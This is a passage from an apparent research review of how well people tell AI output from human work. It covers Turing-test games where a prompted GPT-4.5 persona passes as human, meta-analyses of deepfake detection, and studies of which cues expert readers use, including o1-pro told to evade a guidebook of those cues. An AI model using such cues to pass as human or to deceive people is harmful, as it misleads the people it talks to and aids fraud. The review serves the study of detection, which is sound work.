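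The number of contestants also matters. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each participant talk for five minutes with a single contestant and say whether it was a human or an AI. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. But they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, as Temtsin and colleagues note, so they could tell GPT-4 from people, though not well. They correctly called GPT-4 an AI 46% of the time and wrongly called people AI 33% of the time, which gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of 0.34, equivalent to about 59% accuracy in a forced choice.

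*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) is more critical of AI passing such two-party tests. It examines a 2023 online game with two-minute chats, in which players identified the bots only 60% of the time, and concludes that developers had merely optimised an AI for a very simple version of the test that people aren't good at. It makes nearly the same criticisms of the GPT-4 study.

The three-party design avoids part of this problem because it is a forced choice. Jones and Bergen say that a machine that wins 50% of three-party games is indistinguishable from a person, but that is true only if each interrogator is at chance. An average near 50% can hide one group that tends to spot the AI and another that tends to mistake it for the human. Llama with the persona, for example, won 56% of its games overall, but 45% against undergraduates and 65% against Prolific participants.

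A win rate well above 50% means that the human and AI conversations differ in a way that interrogators misread. Interrogators who compared a human with GPT-4.5 using its persona identified the human only 27% of the time. Reversing their verdicts would make 73% of them right. By the cap on the area under the ROC curve, that accuracy requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.27 between the human and AI conversations, apart from sampling error.

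Jones and Bergen reply to the objection that GPT-4.5 failed by winning too often. They argue that if two real people competed, the more engaging one might also win most of the time, so a successful AI is like an unusually convincing person. This is a fair answer, but it does not make the model typical of people. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human contestants would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

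### How much of a pass belongs to the prompt

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate, from 36% to 73%. An earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, described by Temtsin and colleagues, found a similar effect on a smaller scale. In that study, ELIZA did better than three of the eight GPT-4 configurations.

In the two-party GPT-4 study, the model posed as a terse young person who doesn't take the game seriously. Temtsin and colleagues regard this persona as a kind of trick and compare it to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges may have forgiven a foreign child's mistakes and evasions, and the GPT-4 persona gets a similar allowance.

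Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions. People wrote ELIZA's rules too, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train a persona into a model, and nobody would then call it a trick. These points show that a prompted model can really pass, but they do not settle whether the skill lies in the model or in the person who wrote the prompt. Bergen takes a middle position in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can seem human but are less able to work out what that takes.

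The Finnish test suggests that newer models can do more of this themselves. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. The model proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves some sentences incomplete, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only the instruction about length. Accounts of earlier Turing tests, with their slang-using young personas, were already online when OpenAI trained the model and may have helped.

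### Imitation, intelligence and deception

Critics argued long before language models existed that passing the test would not demonstrate intelligence. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) summarises the objection by Ned Block, Robert French and others: success reflects human cultural and stylistic habits, not general capability. Jones and Bergen's results support this objection. GPT-4o knows far more than ELIZA, yet interrogators picked the two as human about equally often. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona about doubled how often interrogators picked it, but cannot have doubled its intelligence. Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

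Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the models won by superficial tricks alone, arguing that an AI in a three-party game has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. But a trick is enough if interrogators trust the wrong clue, as did the Finnish interrogators who relied on colloquial language.

A better defence is that conversation is demanding. Segersven and Henttonen consider the test a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community, which usually takes years of participation. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, the result depends on the community, so the same model can pass among Finns and fail among climbers.

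Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. There is no single Turing test, only many Turing-like tests, and it would be better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat, from incredulous ones, who are experts and probe aggressively. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from credulous judges. Rapaport also thinks the nature of intelligence matters less than whether people treat a system as intelligent, which they already do when they accept its answers without checking.

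Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces common criticisms of the test, including that it rewards fooling people and is a poor benchmark for AI, to a reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. Gonçalves argues that a close reading of Turing's 1950 paper refutes several of them. That may clear Turing of those criticisms, but it doesn't show that a five-minute game in which most interrogators make small talk measures intelligence.

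The test is more convincing as a measure of deception than of intelligence. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models", and he and Bergen worry about what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called counterfeit people, systems that can take the place of a real person without anyone noticing. The importance of the prompt weakens a pass as evidence of intelligence but not as evidence that a model can deceive, because a fraudster can try dozens of personas and keep the best one.

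The games may even understate the danger. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was an AI and were trying to find it, whereas Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people in ordinary conversations tend to believe that others are who they say they are. A fraud victim also has no real person in a second window for comparison, so the two-party test is closer to that situation than the three-party test.

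In other respects, fraud is harder than the game. The fraudster may have to keep up the deception for weeks, impersonate someone the victim knows, or sound human on the phone. A request for money can raise suspicions that small talk does not. To gauge this risk better, Jones and Bergen propose longer games, rewards for correct verdicts, expert interrogators, and practice with feedback. Feedback would also show whether people can learn to use the strange questions and jailbreaks that were associated with accurate verdicts, or whether those only worked for people already good at the game.

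## Pooled reviews of human judges

Few experiments on human judges use live conversations. Most use finished items, such as portraits, recordings or essays. Several reviews have pooled these experiments, and the usual summary is that people do about as well as a coin toss. That is roughly right as an average over past experiments, but the average depends heavily on which generators and items the experimenters used.

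### Fifty-six papers up to October 2024

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It defines a deepfake as any AI-made item designed to look real, including text. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, reported the same main figures. A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of many results, and the confidence interval shows how uncertain that average is.

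| Material | Results pooled | Rate of detecting deepfakes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues conclude that people do not detect deepfakes significantly better than chance. But the intervals are wide, and the one for audio is consistent with listeners missing most fakes or catching five out of six. The pooled data provide little evidence of skill, but they do not show that people have none.

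Comparing these rates with 50% is also questionable. They appear to be hit rates without the matching false-positive rates, so a tendency among judges to answer "real" could have lowered them.

Another pooled figure suggests such a leaning. Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64 (interval 0.52 to 0.79) and convert it into a detection accuracy of 39%, which is well below chance and hard to reconcile with 55.5%. The ratio and the 55.5% are consistent if the ratio compares the odds of being right about a fake with the odds of being right about a real item. People who recognise 55.5% of fakes would then recognise about two thirds of real items. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) likewise cites the meta-analysis for the finding that manipulated videos are harder to identify than authentic ones. On an even mix of real and fake items, a judge with these two rates would be right about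 61% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.55, which is a modest skill but better than chance.

Diel and colleagues also pooled d′, which should be the best test of skill, and found no significant difference from chance. However, 67 of their 137 results are detection rates and 62 are odds ratios, which leaves at most eight values of d′. With so few, the analysis could easily miss a real skill.

The last search took place in October 2024, so the generators in the pool are at least two years old, and many are probably much older. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier studies of how well people recognise photorealistic deepfake faces. Five of them tested only StyleGAN2, a 2020 program that produces portraits of nonexistent people. The newest generator in any of the nine dates from 2023.

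### The same number with the opposite verdict

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled only studies of still faces. Across 51 experiments from 36 studies, with 13,197 participants, they found an accuracy of 56.1%. Diel and colleagues report almost exactly the same figure, but Stockner and colleagues conclude that people perform above chance. This is probably because 51 experiments on one narrow task can give an average precise enough to distinguish 56% from 50%, whereas Diel and colleagues had only 18 results for images of all kinds.

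The two meta-analyses agree that the average skill is small, although their verdicts seem to conflict. Stockner and colleagues also found that people recognise real faces better than fake ones. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, since the two groups probably drew on many of the same face studies.

Both groups found that judges did better with help. Diel and colleagues put the detection rate at 65.1% (interval 55.2% to 74.5%) with aids such as training with feedback, support from an AI detector, or software that exaggerates a fake's flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection. Some of these gains come from the software rather than the judges' own ability, and the pooled figure does not show how much.

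Stockner and colleagues also found high heterogeneity, meaning that results differed between experiments by more than sampling error would explain. Accuracy varied with publication year, study quality, the type of deepfake and how people gave their answers. The average can then be precise and still describe hardly any experiment. If half of a large set of studies had a true accuracy of 45% and the other half 65%, the pooled figure would be 55% with a narrow interval, ten points away from the true accuracy in every study.

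### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 newer studies of text, images and voices, with 3,537 judges in total. Ramos considered the studies too different to pool and tallied their conclusions instead. In 17 studies, the researchers said they could not be confident that people did better than chance, and in six they said they could. The other seven reported accuracies between 54% and 78% without taking a clear position.

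Such a tally depends on how researchers describe their results. One team played voice clones and real recordings to 294 listeners and concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to identify clones. The study is therefore among the 17, although the listeners' accuracy was significantly above 50% by Ramos's own calculation.

The calculation covers 34 accuracy estimates, because four of the studies supplied two each. Ramos computed a 95% confidence interval for each estimate. Eight of the intervals lie wholly above 50% and one lies wholly below. The eight include all three for voices, three of the seven for images and only two of the 24 for text. Audio also had the highest rate in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues. Synthetic voices may be easier to recognise than synthetic text, but only three studies tested voices, and those voices came from particular programs.

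These intervals are probably too wide. Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, as if each judge had given only one answer. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so these raters count as not reliably better than chance.

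The choice of sample size can also change whether a mediocre result counts as better than chance. In a study of phishing, 21 security professionals gave 145 correct answers, or 57%, which implies about 254 answers in total. With a sample size of 21, the confidence interval runs from about 36% to 75%. With 254, it runs from about 51% to 63%, so its lower end is just above chance. The second interval is somewhat too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A better analysis would measure how much accuracy varies between judges, but Ramos notes that most of the studies did not publish accuracy for each judge.

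Ten of the 30 studies had 20 judges or fewer, so many of the verdicts of "no better than chance" reflect the size of the study more than the ability of the judges. The highest and lowest accuracies also come from small samples. The highest, 100%, comes from two poetry critics who both recognised an AI poem. The lowest, 28%, is the rate at which 20 language instructors recognised machine translations. Like the rates that Diel and colleagues pooled, the 28% excludes accuracy on human work, so 50% is not the right baseline.

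With better confidence intervals, several estimates would probably be significantly above chance, but people would still not be good at the task. Ramos calculates an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, for documents that readers use to judge someone's competence, such as personal statements and scientific manuscripts.

The review also has gaps. Ramos searched only Scopus, which returned 22,541 records, and screened the first 1,200 in order of relevance, stopping after 100 in a row with no eligible study. Ramos acknowledges that Scopus may miss computer science papers and preprints, where tests of the newest generators tend to appear first. Some of the studies published in 2026 tested ChatGPT-4 or GPT-4o, which by then were well behind the best models.

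### Why the average is not a constant

An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how much a review's result depends on which generators its studies used. They randomly assigned 524 people to one of five face generators. Before any training, each person saw faces one at a time and judged whether each was a real photograph or a deepfake. The real photographs came from the same collection in every group, so the groups differed mainly in the generator.

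| Generator | Year | Accuracy before training |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 2025 | 78% |

A reviewer who averaged the five groups would report that people are right 72% of the time. If Guo and colleagues had tested only StyleGAN2, as many earlier researchers did, similar participants would have scored 57%, which would have looked like more evidence that humans cannot tell the difference. The newest generators were not the hardest to detect, so an up-to-date review could find higher accuracy than the older studies rather than lower, at least for faces made the way Guo and colleagues made them.

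A reviewer also cannot assume that images from new generators are easy to recognise. In one of the studies that Ramos includes, people recognised 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev.

Experimenters also choose which outputs to show. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) made more than 3,000 AI images and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images, generated 482 more from the same prompts and showed people all of them. The chosen images were harder to recognise as AI-made than 84% of the unselected ones. Their main analysis also excluded the 68 AI images and four real ones that more than 90% of people had judged correctly.

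Kamali and colleagues wanted to study difficult images, so these choices made sense. But a meta-analyst who includes their 76% accuracy on AI images is pooling a result for hand-picked fakes with results from studies that used whatever the generator produced. Which kind of sample is more realistic depends on the use. A fraudster who needs one convincing portrait can generate dozens and keep the best, while someone who floods a website with thousands of images probably can't check them all.

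Accuracy also depends on whether judges expect AI. One study in the review by Ramos had 21 women chat with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Judges who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, and those who did not know were right 52% of the time. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) found the same problem across 40 pre-2024 studies of manipulated video, images and audio. Average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4% when researchers asked directly whether an item was fake, and detection ranged from 0% to 83.5% when they did not tell participants about the manipulation.

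Even that range combines different measures. The 0% comes from a study that asked participants to summarise its purpose in their own words, and none mentioned suspecting that the video was manipulated. The 83.5% is the share of low-quality face swaps in which viewers commented on visible flaws, but a viewer can notice a flaw without concluding that the video is fake. Other studies used rating scales, and one scored a correct answer given with 82% confidence as 0.82. Somoray and colleagues judged a meta-analysis unsuitable because the designs and measures varied so much.

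Research on text has the same difficulty. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) calls the existing studies "incomparable in almost every aspect", since they differ in purpose, genre, participants, language, presentation and AI model. The paper offers only guesses about which of these differences explains why some studies found people slightly better than chance and others did not.

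Pooled reviews are poor evidence about trends in human accuracy. Ramos suggests that accuracy has not improved, or at least has not kept up with the growing realism of AI content. But the pooled figure can stay near 55% because people and generators have both stayed the same, because both have improved at a similar rate, or because researchers keep choosing items that are neither too easy nor too hard. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the same items to new judges, or new items to judges whose skill they had already measured.

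## People judging finished texts

In studies of written text, some readers did no better than chance, while one panel of five misjudged only one of 300 articles. Most of the readers near chance had no particular practice, whereas the panel members regularly used chatbots for their own writing.

### Ordinary readers

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news texts on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The human texts came from news outlets and databases of known misinformation, and the machine texts came from six language models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The average ratings of the two kinds differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, a measure comparable to d′. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

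The study is weaker evidence than its 2,318 judgments suggest. About 98% of the texts were machine-made, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare the models with one another. That leaves only about 46 judgments of human texts, too few to rule out a gap of 0.3, which would be a modest but real skill. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile, because 1,054 participants rating at least five texts each, as Loth and colleagues report, would have made at least 5,270 judgments.

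Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, which Loth and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue. But 98% of the texts were machine-made, so participants would also become more accurate by answering "machine" more often. The decline is uncertain too, because three quarters of the participants rated 22 texts or fewer.

The same team reached a different conclusion about fatigue in the later *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). On the same platform, 504 people were right about a text's source roughly 56% of the time throughout the session, but their ability to spot false news fell from 71% in the first ten answers to 61% in the 21st to 30th. The researchers call this trend exploratory, and few people can have got that far, since the average was fewer than five judgments each. So there is little evidence that fatigue makes people worse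 at recognising AI text.

Fiction gives similar results. For *Bot or not*, published in a journal in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 905 adults read both human-written and AI-generated short stories. The readers guessed the stories' origins no better than chance. In a separate experiment, other people read one story each and rated the AI's work higher, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated any story higher if they were told a human had written it. Readers who assume the better story is the human one will therefore tend to attribute the AI's story to a human.

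The fantasy author Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words. He and three other novelists, including Robin Hobb, wrote the human stories. The four have sold about 15 million books between them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers could not reliably tell their stories from the AI's and preferred the AI's.

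Readers do not find it much easier to identify AI output in personal and academic writing. In the review by Ramos, 17 medical-school admissions readers correctly classified 56% of personal statements, and 60 trainee teachers correctly classified 49.9% of student essays. University lecturers did somewhat better on academic excerpts, recognising 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction could not reliably classify abstracts from their own field. But people show consistent skill on some tasks. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read short justifications of moral and non-moral choices, and their accuracy was always above chance but below 75%.

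The largest set of results comes from a public quiz on hotel reviews, described in Lancaster University's *Text editions*. By July 2026 it had 7,066 scored responses, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 65%. Many players arrived through a Guardian article on how AI is changing language, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. In February the average had been 61%, from only 589 responses. The rise doesn't show that anyone improved, because nearly all the July players were new.

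The scores also vary more than they would if every player were equally skilled. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 3.4 points, but the actual variance is 5.0. The excess implies that players' underlying accuracy varies, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Roughly one player in eight would then be right at least 75% of the time in the long run, although the average player misjudges about one review in three.

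### The cues that readers trust

One explanation of why ordinary readers fail is that they rely on intuitive rules that are wrong. In experiments that Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published in 2023, using language models that are now long obsolete, participants judged whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb. They could not reliably tell. *LLM or Human?* notes that they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. A language model can use "I" as often as a person does, and a user who knows the rule can instruct it to.

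Hancock and his colleagues suggested changing the AI's writing instead of trying to change its readers. Stanford HAI describes their idea of giving AI text a recognisable "accent" that people would notice without effort.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* shows how such rules mislead people. The researchers had GPT-4o continue Czech texts, then showed readers the AI's continuation beside the author's own, each about 100 words long. The 254 participants, most of them young and highly educated, each judged which passage was human in 17 pairs. Those who received no feedback were right 55% of the time.

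These readers tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and their odds of being right were about eight times as high when it was. They also seem to have expected AI prose to be static and full of nouns, so they did worse when GPT-4o's passage was the livelier one. A few were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a mistaken rule.

Even when readers without feedback chose the top of the seven-point confidence scale, they were wrong more often than right. A teacher who feels certain that a student used a chatbot may be no more reliable.

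News readers may also take false content as a sign of AI writing, which could help accurate AI texts pass as human. In the later study by Loth and colleagues, participants recognised the source of 59% of false AI-written texts but only 45% of accurate ones.

### Readers who write with chatbots

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) began by paying five people to read 60 English nonfiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same headlines and subtitles, with instructions on length and target publication.

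Four of the readers did not use chatbots for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people who often used chatbots for tasks such as editing and copywriting, and all of them did about as well. Russell and colleagues call these five readers experts, although none had received training or feedback for the task.

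The experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles. One set came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. In the other two, the researchers tried to disguise the AI's writing. The table gives each expert's hit rate, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
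|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Expert 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Expert 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| Expert 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Expert 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Majority of the five | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

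The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro piece that passed as human. No single expert was as accurate, and on average they were right about 91% of the time. Voting removes many individual errors if the judges make them on different articles. For example, if five judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99% of the time.

The experts probably came close to this because they relied on different clues. Only one noticed the names that recur in AI text, although most of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another judged whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third paid attention to how the article flowed.

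Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the experts' explanations. They knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the non-experts were suspicious of any fancy word. Sentence structure came next, at 36%. One expert noticed frequent comparisons of the form "it's not just this, it's this". The experts also expected people to make small grammatical mistakes, while the non-experts thought correct grammar pointed to a human. About a quarter of the explanations mentioned originality, and somewhat fewer mentioned quotations that were too formal or too similar to the surrounding text.

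Paraphrasing did not fool the experts, and may have made the AI's characteristic words more noticeable. They mentioned such words in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for the originals.

To make the AI articles even harder to spot, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the clues into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade a reader who followed it. The experts' majority vote was still right on every article. Some signs remained, such as the habit of giving people titles like "Dr." and "Prof.". But the experts were less confident, and Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles as AI-written.

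These results cover professionally edited articles in American English, so they don't show whether the same people could recognise AI in a text message or a student's essay.

### What separates good judges from poor ones

The studies use different tasks, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Converting them to d′ puts them on one rough scale:

| Readers and texts | Result | d′ |
|---|---|---|
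| Online participants, news texts | Average ratings almost equal | 0.04 |
| Four people who don't write with chatbots, articles | 57% hits, 52% false positives | 0.13 |
| Czech readers without feedback, short passages | 55% in a forced choice | 0.19 |
| University lecturers, academic excerpts | 57% hits, 36% false positives | 0.53 |
| Czech readers with feedback, short passages | 65% in a forced choice | 0.55 |
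| Quiz players, hotel reviews | 65% on single reviews | 0.76 if unbiased |
| Five people who write with chatbots, GPT-4o articles | 93% hits, 4% false positives | 3.2 |

The gap between the last group and the rest is very large, and experience with AI prose is the most obvious explanation. *Bot or not* gives this some support, because readers who rated their own AI expertise highly were better at guessing the origins of stories, while those who claimed expertise in literature were not. But in the Czech study, people who used AI more often were no more accurate. That question covered any use of AI, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never look at its style as closely as someone who edits its drafts. The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues may also have been good editors to begin with, and comparing five people with four can't separate the two explanations.

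Familiarity with the type of document seems to matter less. Lecturers, admissions readers and peer reviewers had poor or modest results when judging kinds of text they know well. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* describes an earlier study in which experienced English teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays but could not classify weak ones correctly. The paper's explanation is that the teachers did not realise a chatbot may write badly.

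The two physical therapy raters in the review by Ramos are an exception. They recognised nearly every AI-written application statement, while the medical-school readers, who had a very similar task, were right only 56% of the time. The statements the two raters saw may have shared some obvious feature, or both raters may have been unusually skilled, but two raters are too few to tell.

Feedback helps people spot AI text even when nobody explains the cues. In the Czech study, the half of participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right reached 65% accuracy. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. Those who got feedback also became better at judging their own accuracy, and were usually right when they felt most confident. The study cites an earlier experiment in which examples with explanations significantly improved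 people's accuracy, but instructions about which cues to trust did not. However, the Czech readers practised only on GPT-4o text generated with a single prompt, so they may have learned to recognise that model's style and little about AI text in general.

Taking more time may help a little. In the later news study, answers that took longer than 34 seconds were right 56% of the time, and quicker ones 48%. But Loth and colleagues did not account for differences between people who answered quickly and people who answered slowly, and response time made no significant difference in the Czech study. The non-experts who judged news and magazine articles had to explain every decision in a paragraph, but they looked for the wrong things and still scored near chance.

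In a chat study that Ramos includes, forewarned participants scored 85% and the others 52%. The warning may have helped people notice more, or it may only have made them readier to answer "AI". Signal detection theory allows the second explanation. On an even mix of human and AI partners, an unbiased judge who is right 85% of the time has a d′ of about 2.1. A judge with the same sensitivity who rarely suspects an AI, and so catches only 4% of them, is right 52% of the time. With only 21 participants, the study can't settle which explanation is correct.

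Tests of finished text probably overstate how often people catch AI in daily life, because asking whether a text is AI-generated alerts them to the possibility. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an emailed apology. One group got no information about the source, as in everyday life, while others learned that the writer was a human, an AI, or possibly either. Participants who knew that a message came from an AI judged it more harshly, but as the title indicates, most people do not realise this on their own.

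Longer texts should in theory help readers, but only if they can use the extra evidence. The non-experts who judged whole articles did no better than the Czech readers who judged 100-word passages, and longer Reddit discussions did not help the participants tested by Bouleimen and colleagues. Lawrence believes that AI still struggles with longer texts, and that human authors would have won every time if he had compared 20,000-word novellas. He could not find enough readers for such a test, or authors willing to write for it.

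Results also depend on which generator wrote the text and how. Hungarian readers in the review by Ramos identified the source of stories 66% of the time, whereas readers of English stories in *Bot or not* were at chance. The difference could come from the language, the model, or the stories themselves. Specially training the AI may make the task even harder. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing experts preferred human stories to those of an AI given simple instructions, but often preferred the AI's after researchers trained it on real authors' books. These preferences don't show whether the experts could identify the source, but they suggest that experts who recognise AI by its weak writing would lose that clue.

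### Whether the skill carries over to newer models

The evidence from Russell and colleagues suggests that experts' ability to recognise AI text carried over to unfamiliar models, at least up to early 2025. Four of the five experts recognised o1-pro's articles about as well as GPT-4o's, though they had never seen a model of that kind. Most could also recognise Claude's articles, including three who had not used Claude before.

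The two experts who had trouble show how skill can become outdated. Expert 2 had no experience with Claude and relied heavily on lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. When Claude wrote the AI articles, this expert missed six of 30 and wrongly flagged nine of 30 human articles. Expert 3 caught every Claude article but only five of 30 from o1-pro, and none once the researchers had disguised its writing. O1-pro used contractions and slang, which Expert 3 took as signs of a human, much as the Finnish interrogators trusted colloquial language. Nobody told Expert 3 about the mistakes, so nothing prompted a change of approach.

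No one seems to have published a retest of these experts, or of similar readers, with the leading models of 2026. We therefore know that the skill lasted through a change of model within a few months, but not whether it has lasted through two years of new models. People who write with chatbots every day have presumably kept learning, since they see each new model's style as they work, but we don't know whether they have kept up.

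*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language models of late 2026 recognise AI text about as well as trained detectors do. AI text therefore still contains signs that a skilled reader could find. Most people's poor scores are a failure of readout, in the sense used earlier, at least for texts that nobody made a special effort to disguise.

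Some of the differences have even grown. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, had 240 people and four ChatGPT models answer the same exam question. The AI essays were longer and more varied in vocabulary than the human ones, and the two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. The human essays hardly varied with the writers' education or with whether English was their first language. But readers may not perceive such differences, and a user could ask a model for plainer words.

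The structure of a text may be a more lasting clue to AI authorship than its vocabulary. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, which tend to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. People's stories are more morally ambiguous and move around more in time. Replacing overused words would not change these habits. The analysis did not test whether readers notice the difference.

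Retesting human experts would not cost much. Russell and colleagues spent about $865 on each expert for all 300 articles. If they gave the same five experts new articles by 2026 models, any change in accuracy would reflect changes in the generators and in what the experts had learned since. Adding a second group of people who had only recently started writing with chatbots would help separate these two effects.

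## People judging images, video and voices

Skilled readers of AI text seem to have learned its signs by working with chatbots. Untrained people often judge AI-made images, video and speech about as badly as untrained readers judge AI text, even though nearly everyone has spent a lifetime looking at faces and hearing voices. They find some AI portraits more real than photographs.

### Images, video and sound in one survey

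Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tested 1,276 people in North America on a mix of images, silent videos, audio clips and videos with sound. To imitate scrolling through social media, they asked participants to go at their usual browsing speed, gave no feedback and did not say how many items were AI-made. The clips lasted five or six seconds. All the AI items came from tools publicly available before 2024.

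Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. They were right about 64.6% of real items and 38.8% of items with AI content, largely because they leaned clearly towards answering "real". They called 35.4% of the real items fake, so they suspected slightly more than a third of the items whether or not AI had made them. These rates give a d′ of about 0.09.

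Cooke and colleagues conclude that human perception is no longer a suitable defence against deceptive AI media. That is reasonable for people scrolling quickly, but the survey was not designed to measure what people can do when they look closely. Earlier studies of video and audio typically found higher accuracy, a difference the researchers attribute to their survey's more lifelike conditions. The items also differed between studies, so browsing speed may not be the only reason.

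Sound seemed to help a little. Participants judged a set of 30 videos correctly 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without it. However, they chose between "real" and "AI" for silent videos, while for videos with sound they had to say whether the picture, the sound, both or neither came from an AI, so the 50% baseline may not apply to the videos with sound. Participants also did slightly better with languages they spoke fluently (54.5%) than with foreign ones (51.3%). Older people did worse than younger ones, especially when there was sound. People who said they knew a lot about deepfakes scored 51.9%, and those who knew little or nothing scored 51.1%.

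Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz (2025) covered only images but had many more participants. Over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes, whereas participants in the survey by Cooke and colleagues were less accurate on faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.7%).

The generators may explain the reversal. All the AI faces in the survey came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to make images and another, trained against it, learns to tell them from real ones. Some of the survey's other AI images came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. But the type of generator is not the only factor. FLUX.1-dev is also a diffusion model, and people seldom recognised its images as AI-made in a study that Ramos reviewed. A single accuracy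 figure for "images" therefore depends on the mix of generators and subjects tested.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

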